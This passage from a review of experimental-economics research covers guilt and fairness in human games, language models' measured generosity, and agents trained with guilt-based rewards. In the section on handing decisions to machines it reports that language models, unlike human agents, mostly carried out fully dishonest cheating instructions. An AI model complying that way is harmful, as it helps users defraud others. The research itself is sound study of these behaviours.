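The models of guilt fit these results poorly. In the choice between $6 for the dictator with $1 for the stranger and $5 for each, the selfish option gains the dictator $1. If the stranger expects $5, it also leaves the stranger with $4 less than expected, so belief-based guilt deters the dictator if θ exceeds 1/4.

She can now avoid the information. If she takes the $6 without looking, there is an even chance that she lets the stranger down by $4, so her utility is 6 − 2θ. If she looks, she can take $6 half the time without hurting him and choose the equal split otherwise, for a utility of 5.5. She should look whenever θ exceeds 1/4, the same threshold as before. Anyone who feels enough guilt to share should therefore also click the button to look.

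A second dictator does not change that threshold either. If the other dictator chooses the selfish option with probability p, a dictator who also chooses it gains p dollars on average and adds 4p dollars to the stranger's expected disappointment. Both amounts are proportional to p, so the threshold stays the same. Delegation also leaves it unchanged. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game without punishment, a dictator has no reason to delegate, because she should choose the fair option herself if she feels enough guilt and the unfair option herself if she does not.

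| Situation | Belief-based guilt | Guilt as inequality aversion | Flat cost of knowingly choosing the unfair option | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator can avoid knowing about the harm | No change | No change | More selfish choices | More selfish choices |
| The unfair split needs two dictators to agree | No change | More selfish choices | Fewer selfish choices | Many more in the original study, no clear change in Jena |
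| The dictator can delegate, without punishment | No reason to delegate | No reason to delegate | Some delegate | 17% delegated |

Inequality aversion predicts more selfishness with two dictators because the second one shares the gain. Each dictator compares herself both with the stranger, who has less, and with her partner, who has the same amount, and this raises the threshold for β from 0.2 to 0.4. A flat cost fits the first and third situations well if people incur it only for choices they knowingly make themselves. It does not fit the mouse experiment, where it should have deterred people equally in both treatments.

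None of the three kinds of guilt matches all the results. People seem to care about how directly and how knowingly they cause harm, as well as how much harm they expect to cause.

### Handing decisions to machines

Kirchkamp and Strobel also paired some dictators with a computer. The computer chose the selfish option as often as human dictators had in an earlier session, and participants knew this. A second person received the co-dictator's payoff but made no decision.

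Dictators felt about as responsible with a computer as with a human co-dictator, and in both cases clearly less responsible than dictators who decided alone. Their guilt ratings were also nearly the same with either partner. Dictators paired with a computer chose selfishly at a rate between those of dictators deciding alone and dictators paired with a human, but none of the differences was significant. A conference version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the summary of the 2018 version reports none. The 2018 figures partly support both reports, since sharing the decision reduced perceived responsibility but the type of partner made little difference.

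People may still care whether they delegate to a human or a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel report that Gogoll and Uhl (2016) let participants delegate a decision that affected a third person to either a human or an algorithm that behaved exactly as humans had. Only 27 percent chose the algorithm. Observers also rewarded people more for delegating to a human, whatever the outcome, which suggests that delegating to a machine is a rather poor way to avoid blame.

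People may cheat more when they can delegate the task to a machine. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to give a machine explicit rules. Cheating also increased when they instructed the machine by choosing its training data. When they only had to set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than about 16 percent were honest.

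People who gave the machine rules had to spell out the lie, while those who gave it a goal could ask for profit and leave the lie to the machine. Setting a goal is like leaving the button unclicked in the dictator game, because both let people avoid facing exactly what they are doing.

Human agents were also much more likely than language models to refuse fully dishonest instructions. When a person delegates to another person, the conscience of either one can prevent the harm. If a machine simply complies, only the user's guilt can prevent it, and giving a vague instruction seems to weaken that guilt. Köbis and colleagues found that explicit prohibitions written for the particular task were usually the most effective at making the models refuse.

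### Machines as partners

People may also feel less guilt when the other player is a machine. According to Kirchkamp and Strobel's summary, De Melo and colleagues (2016) found that people offered more money to human partners than to artificial ones and were more likely to feel guilty with humans. In experiments by Karpus and colleagues (2021), people expected artificial partners to be as cooperative as human ones but were less willing to cooperate in return. They were more willing to exploit an artificial partner that they expected to cooperate, and had no particular fear of being cheated. Karpus and colleagues (2025) later found this difference in the United States but not in Japan, where people treated human and artificial partners much alike.

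One explanation for lower fairness, trust and cooperation with machines is that a machine has no use for money and cannot be disappointed, so neither inequality aversion nor belief-based guilt should apply to it. But Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that all three also fell when ChatGPT made decisions for a human partner. If people mainly cared about who bears the loss, this should have made little difference, because the human still bore it.

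Researchers call the lower level of cooperation with machines the machine penalty. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied it with nearly 2,000 people who contributed repeatedly to a common pool. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with partners they took to be machines, but the penalty disappeared only when they could do both.

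Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tried to remove the penalty by changing the machine's character. They had 1,152 people in China play a Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. Each player sent their partner two messages before choosing. Mutual cooperation paid 70 points each and mutual defection 40. If only one player defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

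The machine partners ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, with one of three instructions. The cooperative version was told to care about both players' payoffs, and the selfish version only about its own. The fair version was told to care about fairness and both players' payoffs but to put itself first. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, reports that half of the participants knew whether their partners were machines. The table covers those participants and gives differences in standard deviations.

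| Machine partner | How it behaved | Participants' cooperation, compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Mostly cooperated, but sometimes broke a promise | 0.11 lower, not significant |
| Cooperative | Almost always cooperated | 0.52 lower |
| Selfish | Mostly defected, and often broke its promises | 0.97 lower |

Only the fair version won about as much cooperation as human partners did. Participants exploited the cooperative version even though the payoffs alone give people less reason to defect against a partner that always cooperates. In this game, defecting against a partner who cooperates earns 10 extra points, while defecting against a partner who defects saves 30.

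Wang and colleagues also found that participants cooperated most with machines that occasionally broke their promises. The comparison combines three versions that also differed in other ways, including what they wrote, and nobody varied the number of broken promises separately, so it does not show that a machine would gain by breaking a few. Experts who read the fair version's reasoning judged that it usually broke a promise to avoid risk or an unequal result, not to exploit its partner.

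The study did not measure guilt, but it gives some reason to doubt that guilt explains the fair version's success. Participants thought all three versions were less capable of feeling than a person. The best predictor of whether participants cooperated was how much cooperation they expected from other participants, and those who played with the fair version expected the most. They seem to have cooperated because they thought it was the normal thing to do. Agreements to cooperate were also more common between participants and the fair version than between people, but participants were more likely to break them.

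## How language models weigh other players' payoffs

Economists have also used language models as players in games. They give a model the instructions written for human participants, record its choices, and fit the same utility functions to those choices as they do for people. The models discussed here had only their developers' usual training, with no additional training in economics or ethics.

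### GPT-4o in games built for people

In February 2026, Lu and colleagues reported how GPT-4o played the three games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with 112 people: a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, a trust game, and an ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or an unequal split and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with very little.

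Lu and colleagues used six sets of payoffs for each of three games and ran all 18 scenarios in each of 50 sessions. Every scenario was a separate conversation, so GPT-4o had no record of its earlier answers. It had to state a choice for each role and estimate what other participants would do.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: first player cooperates | 30% | 97% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: second player cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% |
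| Prisoner's Dilemma: second player cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% |
| Trust game: first player trusts | 44% | 97% |
| Trust game: second player shares | 33% | 95% |
| Ultimatum game: first player proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% |
| Ultimatum game: second player accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% |

The payoffs hardly affected GPT-4o's cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 18 to 43 percent of human first players cooperated, depending on the payoffs, compared with 94 to 100 percent for GPT-4o. Raising the hypothetical value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 made no difference either. The clearest exception was the most unequal ultimatum offer, which gave the responder 15 points and the proposer 85. GPT-4o accepted it 54 percent of the time, while people accepted it 81 percent of the time.

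GPT-4o's estimates were also largely unrelated to its choices. People expected 33 percent of first players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, close to the 30 percent who did. GPT-4o estimated 53 percent but cooperated almost every time itself.

In the same tests, two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated and gave low estimates of other players' cooperation. The only exception was that they accepted ultimatum offers. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. So one can't assume that language models in general are as generous as GPT-4o and models like it.

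### What a guilt parameter of 0.61 means

Lu and colleagues summarised the choices with van Leeuwen and Alger's utility function, which combines inequality aversion with the morality of Homo moralis:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead.

The payoffs and gaps are averages over what the player expects the other to do. The model assumes that a player is more likely, but not certain, to choose a strategy with higher utility, and fitting selects the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Here "guilt" means β, which represents guilt as inequality aversion.

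Three of the same researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, later gave different figures for GPT-4o in a policy paper, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*. The paper has no date but cites work from June 2026.

| Parameter | People | GPT-4o, February 2026 version | GPT-4o, policy paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| β, guilt as inequality aversion | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| α, envy | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
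| κ, degree of morality | 0.10 | 0.05 | Indistinguishable from zero |

Chen and colleagues do not explain the change. They cite the 2025 version of the study, so the policy paper's figures may be the older ones. In both versions, β is more than twice the human value, but GPT-4o is less envious than people in one and about as envious in the other.

Taken literally, a β above 0.5 describes a player who would rather give away a point than stay ahead. But the games can't measure β very precisely in a player as uniform as GPT-4o. If the first player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has cooperated, the second cooperates too when her β exceeds her gain from defecting divided by the lead that defecting would give her. The table applies this rule to the six sets of payoffs, ignoring κ.

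| Second player's gain from defecting | Lead if she defects | β needed to cooperate | People who cooperated | GPT-4o cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 80 | 0.56 | 15% | 90% |
| 35 | 80 | 0.44 | 20% | 100% |
| 25 | 80 | 0.31 | 31% | 98% |
| 15 | 60 | 0.25 | 29% | 100% |
| 15 | 80 | 0.19 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 60 | 0.08 | 50% | 98% |

People cooperate more as the required β falls, as expected if they weigh the gain against the inequality. GPT-4o cooperates throughout. Any β above 0.56 predicts this, but so does a fixed rule of always cooperating regardless of the payoffs.

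The other two kinds of guilt fit these choices just as well. A fixed penalty of more than 45 points for defecting would explain them, as would belief-based guilt with θ above about 2, if GPT-4o's own estimates of how often people return cooperation are used as the first player's expectations. The label "guilt" comes from the utility function the researchers chose to fit. The data can't distinguish an aversion to being ahead from an aversion to letting someone down, and are even less able to rule out a habit of picking the cooperative answer.

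Inequality aversion does not explain GPT-4o's choices in one variant. When Lu and colleagues used the exact instructions given to the human participants, GPT-4o also cooperated after the other player had defected, which a player with the usual inequality aversion never does. Lu and colleagues describe the parameters as a compact summary of behaviour with no direct psychological meaning, and suggest that GPT-4o may be following a fixed rule of cooperating when possible.

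The same difficulty affects estimates from simpler games. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, divide a sum of money as dictators. Most offered close to half. The paper reports the weights on being ahead as logarithms. Converted back, they exceed 1 for eight of the nine models with estimates, compared with about 0.4 for people. Fehr and Schmidt thought even a weight of 1 very implausible. But every weight above 0.5 predicts an equal split in this game, so the excess reflects how consistently the models split the money equally more than how strongly they would resist a larger temptation.

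How much the models gave depended heavily on their assigned role. Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1 percent when asked to advise the dictator, but gave about 45 percent when asked to take the dictator's role in the same third-person story. Models also drew on what they had learned about the experiments. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that people commonly accept offers of that size, which is irrelevant for a dictator, who keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses.

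Google's Gemma models show how much the choice of game can matter. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the dictator game, so Cook and colleagues could not estimate its parameters. In an ultimatum game, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated a Gemma model's β at 0.54 and its α at 0.45, and described this as a bias toward guilt. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemma, but a proposer in an ultimatum game also has a selfish reason to be generous, because the other player can refuse the offer.

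### Newer models are generous until the game is strategic

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts give the most recent estimates in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They tested three mid-sized models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, on their own computers. Comparable estimates do not yet seem to exist for the leading companies' largest current models.

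Abels and colleagues measured each model's preferences twice, first with 15 choice tasks (ten established and five of their own design) and then with three games. In many of the tasks, the model divides money between itself and someone who cannot affect the outcome. In the games, it plays with a scripted partner whose rule is disclosed in the prompt. In one game, contributing to a common fund costs the contributor but raises the players' combined payoff. In another, both players risk a loss unless their contributions reach a threshold. In the third, they draw on a shared stock that can collapse. The utility function included the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. The researchers estimated planning errors and random choices separately to avoid mistaking them for selfishness.

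All three models put about equal weight on their own and the other person's payoff in the choice tasks, but in the games their weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Short-sightedness can't fully explain this difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models took more for themselves than the choice tasks predicted.

The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings. Abels and colleagues treat being ahead and being behind as equally bad, so they don't separately measure guilt as an aversion to being ahead, but their results give no sign of the strong aversion that Lu and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o. The difference could be because the models are newer or because the games and the utility function differ. Perhaps a request to divide money is easy to recognise as a test of fairness, while a game with several rounds looks like a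 problem to solve. A generous split in a dictator game is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a partner.

A description of the model's character changed the results far more than the choice of model did. The average weight on the partner's payoff in the games was 0.05 when the prompt told the models to care only about themselves and 0.93 when it told them to care only about others. Assigning agents an attitude to risk can also affect this weight. In joint decisions about risk, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) estimated an average weight on the partner's payoff of 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents running on Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024. The figure for the agents ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 depending on which attitudes to risk the researchers had assigned to the pair.

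### Do the payoffs matter?

A player who weighs other people's interests should be more willing to help when the player loses less by it or the other person gains more. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after every possible outcome of the previous round, rather than watching the models play. One set of tests amounts to a donation game in which helping gives the partner 10 points and takes between 0 and 10 from the helper.

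As the cost rose, GPT-5 cooperated less and Gemini 2.5 Pro played more suspiciously. GPT-5 almost always defected when the cost was very high. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same strategy at every cost below 10, defecting only after a round in which its partner had exploited it. When the prompt announced exactly ten rounds, every model except GPT-5 cooperated to the end. Pal and colleagues call this a failure to exploit the opponent, which is fair if the only goal is to score points. But a player with enough aversion to being ahead would also cooperate in the last round, so cooperating then isn't necessarily a mistake.

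In the same data, some models behaved in a way that looks like repentance but could also be imitation. In the basic version of the game, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated in the round after exploiting a cooperative partner. Llama 3.3 did so in 49 of 50 trials, GPT-5 in 27, Gemini 2.5 Pro in one and GPT-4o in none. Simulated agents that incur a guilt penalty after defecting also do this if they are repenters, but so does any player who copies the partner's last move, because the partner had just cooperated.

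*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) varied the sum at stake from 20 to 200,000 rupees for ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an earlier experiment in north-east India, with stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, people offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Of the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the stakes rose.

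This is weaker evidence of indifference to payoffs than it may seem, because multiplying every amount by a thousand leaves the best choice unchanged in the Fehr-Schmidt model. Stronger evidence is that five of the ten models, including GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, gave a larger share as dictators than as proposers in the ultimatum game, where the other player could reject a low offer. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 offered more when the other player could reject the offer.

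Wording can override all of this. A single added sentence, telling the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, moved all five of Pal and colleagues' models to constant defection. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the prompt told each model how similar the other player was to itself. Changes in the size of the payoffs barely affected the main models' cooperation, but rewording the signal turned Claude's inconsistent play into steady defection. (Cooperation with a near-copy need not be generous in any case. If both will choose alike, each earns more when both cooperate.)

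Even preferences that don't involve other people shift in this way. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated the risk aversion of twelve models from their choices between investments. The models ranked the investments sensibly, but moving an option within the list or adding a clearly worse one changed how strongly they favoured one investment over another. A parameter estimated from one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

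### Can models stand in for people?

Some researchers hope to use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used language models to repeat an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played 121 two-player games. People cooperated 48 percent of the time. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 cooperated 40 percent of the time, in broadly the same games as people did. Mistral cooperated 72 percent of the time. Qwen 2.5 averaged 57 percent, and its choices closely followed the Nash equilibrium.

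Llama's match with human behaviour depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they just asked for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern emerged after they guided the model through the reasoning and had a second model discard answers with faulty logic. Real participants' answers aren't filtered this way, so the result shows only that Llama can produce human-like averages with this guidance and filtering.

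In longer games, models can be much more cooperative than people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in all 100 rounds and earned 300 units. People who changed partners between rounds averaged 157, less than any of the five models tested. The models' cooperation leaves everyone involved better off, but a simulation built on such models would badly overstate how well strangers cooperate.

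### Reported emotions, punishment and remorse

A few studies ask models about emotions directly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents built from four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In its game, an observer sees one player divide 30 points with another. The observer has 10 points and can spend between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. Before and after deciding, participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were.

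The models punished more often than people and were less sensitive to the cost of punishing. Their punishment jumped when a split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, whereas people punished more as splits became more unequal. Unpleasant feelings were also much more closely linked to punishment in the three newer models than in people, with a correlation of −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people.

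Liu and colleagues also left out the emotion questions for some agents, and found that agents punished more when the questions were included. They regard this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. The comparison does show that the questions have an effect, but the result would be the same whether or not anything like an emotion lay behind the numbers the models gave. A model that has just written down a strongly negative number has that number in its text when it chooses, and punishing is the consistent way to continue.

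Outrage also differs from guilt, because the observer has harmed nobody, is not ahead because of anything she did, and owes the divider nothing. The study is useful here mainly for its evidence about o3-mini, which almost never cooperated in Lu and colleagues' games and looked purely selfish. A selfish player would never pay to punish a stranger, as o3-mini did in this study. The two studies used different prompts, and Liu and colleagues gave their agents personas, but it is hard to see how one set of preferences could describe both results.

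Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to descriptions of other people's conduct. Seven models rated actions from 1 (a clear violation) to 7, with and without a phrase such as "feeling joy". Pleasant emotions generally raised the ratings and unpleasant ones lowered them, by more than a point in the most sensitive model, Qwen3-8B. In a second set of cases, adding an emotion reversed the ranking of a reasonable and an unreasonable claim up to 20 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less, and human raters showed no systematic shift.

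Remorse was an exception because, although it is unpleasant, it made the language models judge an action more acceptable. Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone players depend on similar forgiveness, but in their model an apology has to lower the apologiser's payoff or be hard to fake. For the language models, the word "remorse" was enough, even when the person was still going ahead with the action.

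### The missing test of belief-based guilt

No study appears to have directly tested belief-based guilt in language models. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what other players would do, but did not ask about its beliefs about what they expected of it. The theory depends on these second-order beliefs.

Researchers could easily run such a test by putting a model in the second player's position in a trust game, telling it that the first player thinks there is a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance that it will share, and varying the payoffs separately. Belief-based guilt predicts more sharing as the first player's expectation rises, inequality aversion predicts no change, and reciprocity predicts less. With a model like GPT-4o, the gain from not sharing would have to be much larger than in the existing games, because a player that already shares 95 percent of the time can hardly share more.

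Interpreting the answer would be harder, because a model trained to be helpful might treat a stated expectation as a request. It might also take the expectation as a sign of what is normal, as some human participants seem to. To isolate guilt, an experimenter would have to change what the partner expects without changing what the model learns about how others behave.

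## Building guilt and moral preferences into learning agents

The estimates so far describe unmodified language models. Other researchers choose a moral motive and try to build it into an agent. Some put it in the reward the agent learns from, some in examples it learns to imitate, and some in the text it reads before acting.

Researchers usually aim to give the agent a preference, meaning a way of weighing its own payoff against other concerns that carries over to new payoffs and situations. Training may instead teach the agent a rule for one game, such as always hunting the stag, or a reaction to certain words in its instructions. Either can produce just as much cooperation in the training game as a preference would. An experimenter can tell these apart by changing the payoffs until the preference and the rule lead to different actions, or by changing the description while keeping the payoffs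 the same. Chen and colleagues propose both kinds of test in their policy paper.

### Guilt in the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Reward shaping adds a term to the reward to guide learning. In 2018 Hughes and colleagues used the Fehr-Schmidt function to shape rewards, so that each agent lost some reward for being behind the others and some for being ahead of them (the β term, which models guilt as inequality aversion). They reported that this improved cooperation in dilemmas where the harm from selfish behaviour comes later.

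Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used belief-based guilt instead:

reward = own payoff − θ × max(0, what the partner expected − what the partner got).

The agent keeps updating its estimates of p, the probability that its partner will cooperate, and q, the probability that the partner assigns to the agent cooperating (a second-order belief). It uses p and q to calculate the payoff its partner should be expecting.

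Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt, where two hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. These are the payoffs from one of their experiments, with the agent's payoff listed first.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| Agent hunts hare | 30, 0 | 20, 20 |

Both agents hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A selfish agent hunts stag only if p is above 2/3. Now suppose the agent feels guilt and thinks its partner expects 25. If both hunt hare, the partner gets 20, which is 5 less than expected, so the agent's reward is 20 − 5θ. If the agent hunts stag while its partner hunts hare, the agent gets nothing but feels no guilt, because its partner gets 30. If θ is above 4, the agent therefore hunts stag whatever its partner does. Nguyen and colleagues show that when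 this is true of both agents, hunting stag together is the only equilibrium in which neither randomises.

The motive is odd, because the agent gives up 20 so that a partner who has already abandoned the stag hunt can have 10 more. The result also treats the partner's expectation as given. If p and q are equal, the partner's expected payoff is 20 − 10p + 30p², which exceeds 20 only when p is above 1/3. Below that, hunting hare doesn't let the partner down, and hunting hare together remains an equilibrium, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg's theory implies. In this game, strong guilt means an agent needs to be only about half as optimistic before it hunts stag, but it can't help two agents who expect nothing of each other. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that expectations may first have to rise during training.

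This experiment used a θ of 200. Such an agent would give up 200 points to spare its partner one point of disappointment, whereas the Dutch estimates for people were between 0.40 and 0.80. The results are therefore little evidence of what a moderate amount of guilt would do. The agent also calculates its guilt after using both players' actions to revise its estimate of what the partner expected, whereas the 2007 theory uses the partner's expectation before play. As a result, an agent that hunts hare incurs less guilt if it then concludes that its partner expected it to do so.

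The guilt-prone agents learned to cooperate. After 500 steps, they hunted stag more often than agents that felt guilt but never updated their second-order beliefs, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues then moved the game to a 4 × 4 grid, where agents had to walk to a moving stag or a stationary hare.

| Type of agent | Starting near the stag | Starting near the hares |
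|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Did not learn to cooperate | Soon learned to catch hares alone |
| Inequality-averse | Learned to cooperate | Learned to cooperate, but more slowly than the guilt-prone agents |
| Belief-based guilt, second-order beliefs not updated | About as good as inequality aversion | Faster than inequality aversion |
| Belief-based guilt, second-order beliefs updated | About as good as inequality aversion | Fastest |

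The payoffs may explain the difference near the hares. An agent that hunts stag while its partner takes a hare gets nothing and ends up behind, so inequality aversion adds to the loss. But belief-based guilt can make the same action attractive. In a more complex game, agents on an island could work alone to collect treasures worth 10 or attack a dangerous beast worth 300, ideally together. Adding guilt and second-order beliefs to an existing learning method made agents discover the joint attack sooner.

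In all these games, the agents are programmed with a definition of cooperative behaviour. On the island, an agent counts as cooperative if it attacks the beast at least once. The agents therefore don't have to work out what counts as letting someone down.

The designers wrote a preference into the reward, but training produces a policy for a particular game. The grid agents see positions but not payoffs, so a trained agent could not respond if the hare became worth more than the stag. A fair test for a learned preference would train agents on many stag hunts with visible payoffs, then give them new payoffs. One useful case would lower the payoff for hunting hare alone from 30 to 20. Hunting stag alone would then not help the partner, so a guilt-prone agent whose partner is set on hunting hare should hunt hare too, while an agent that has only learned to chase stags would keep doing so.

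### From learning agents to language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi studied populations of learning agents with different moral rewards. Some agents were rewarded for good consequences and others for following a norm. The agents chose partners for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and some types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards cooperation.

A 2024 study built moral preferences into a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further. One reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. Another subtracted a fixed amount whenever the model defected against a partner who had just cooperated. This penalty resembles guilt modelled as a cost after defection, but a learning agent changes its behaviour to avoid the penalty, unlike the agents in evolutionary models. Some of the strategies the model learned carried over to other simple games, which is evidence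 against its having learned only a rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Presenting the same payoffs as, say, a business dispute would show how much the result depends on wording.

### Teaching GPT-4o to be selfish or moral

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, but on worked examples instead of rewards. They first tried instructions alone. When told to be purely self-interested, GPT-4o still cooperated 66 percent of the time as first player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it always cooperated when its partner had done so first. When told to consider what would happen if the other player acted the same way, it almost always cooperated, about as often as it did without the instruction.

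Lu and colleagues defined two agents for the fine-tuning. The selfish agent maximises its own expected payoff, and the moral agent is a Homo moralis with κ = 0.5. Each learned from 400 examples of Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the players move in turn. For each example, Lu and colleagues drew four payoffs between 0 and 100 and assumed that the opponent would behave like an average person, who cooperates 33 percent of the time when moving first, 28 percent of the time after the other player cooperates, and 11 percent of the time after a defection. They calculated the agent's best strategy and wrote out the reasoning step by step. The model learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer.

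In one of their examples, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. The agent is equally likely to play either role. The table applies both utility functions to three of the eight possible strategies.

| Strategy | Expected payoff against an average person | Payoff if both used it | Homo moralis utility, κ = 0.5 |
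|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first; as second player, copy the first | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Cooperate first; as second player, always defect | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

The selfish agent learns the second strategy and the moral agent learns the first. Returning cooperation lowers the agent's expected payoff by only 1.5, because the agent is often the first player and often meets defectors, but each player would get 19 more if both did it. In four out of five examples, Lu and colleagues kept only payoffs for which an altruist or an inequality-averse player would have chosen differently. Without this filter, the agent could have learned generosity in general from the examples.

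They then gave both agents the 18 games that GPT-4o had played before training, and fitted the same utility function to the new choices.

| Parameter | GPT-4o before training | Selfish agent: target | Selfish agent: estimate | Moral agent: target | Moral agent: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β, guilt as inequality aversion | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| α, envy | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
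| κ, degree of morality | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The moral agent's κ came close to its target, which is impressive for 400 examples. But the selfish agent's κ moved the wrong way, ending above the human estimate of 0.10, and its β ended near the human estimate of 0.24. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, or that the training set was too small.

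Individual choices reveal more than these averages. As first player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent cooperated every time, even though defecting would have earned more in five of the six games, given the beliefs in its own training examples. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the many training examples in which cooperating first was best. The agent seems to have learned the answer "cooperate first, then defect" more than how to work out the best choice.

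The trust game is a better test because neither agent had trained on it. In these games, the two players always average 50 if the second player keeps everything. A Homo moralis should therefore keep the money when sharing pays 50 each, and share when it pays 60 or 70 (assuming first players trust about as often as people do). A selfish player should never share. Lu and colleagues also tested both agents without identity cues, to check the effect of the instructions that define each agent's identity and goals. The last four columns show how often each agent shared.

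| If the second player keeps everything | If she shares | Selfish agent, with cues | Selfish agent, no cues | Moral agent, with cues | Moral agent, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for her, 20 for him | 50 each | 40% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 90 for her, 10 for him | 50 each | 82% | 0% | 100% | 16% |
| 80 for her, 20 for him | 60 each | 24% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 for her, 10 for him | 60 each | 66% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
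| 80 for her, 20 for him | 70 each | 36% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 for her, 10 for him | 70 each | 82% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Without the cues, the moral agent followed the theory almost perfectly in a game it had never practised. It also passed a hard case in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gave each player only 45, while exploitation gave one player 90 and the other 10, a higher average. Under the training formula, the best strategy was, by a very small margin, to defect first and to cooperate with a player who had defected. The moral agent without cues did this in every session. No simple rule about being nice would produce this behaviour, so it is fairly good evidence that the model had learned to weigh payoffs.

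With the cues, the pattern is much weaker, and the selfish agent shares more when the temptation to keep the money is greater. In the trust game, the selfish agent's average sharing rate was 55 percent with the cues and 9 percent without them, though Lu and colleagues describe the effect of the cues as limited. An agent with a settled preference should not change its behaviour this much because of a description of itself.

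Neither version did well in the ultimatum game. When the other player proposed a split of 85 and 15, the selfish agent refused every time and got 10 instead of 15. A player who wants only points would accept, as would a Homo moralis, but the moral agent with cues accepted in only 2 percent of sessions. The effects of training extended only to games that resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Vehicles, prices and jailbreaks

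Lu and colleagues also tested the agents outside games. They used questions about self-driving cars from a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which a car must either run over pedestrians or swerve and kill its passengers. The models often refused to answer, so the researchers had to explain in the instructions that nobody would be harmed.

All three models, including untrained GPT-4o, always judged that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. The agents differed when asked to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. In these scenarios, 20 pedestrians were at risk and the agent was travelling with either a relative or a coworker.

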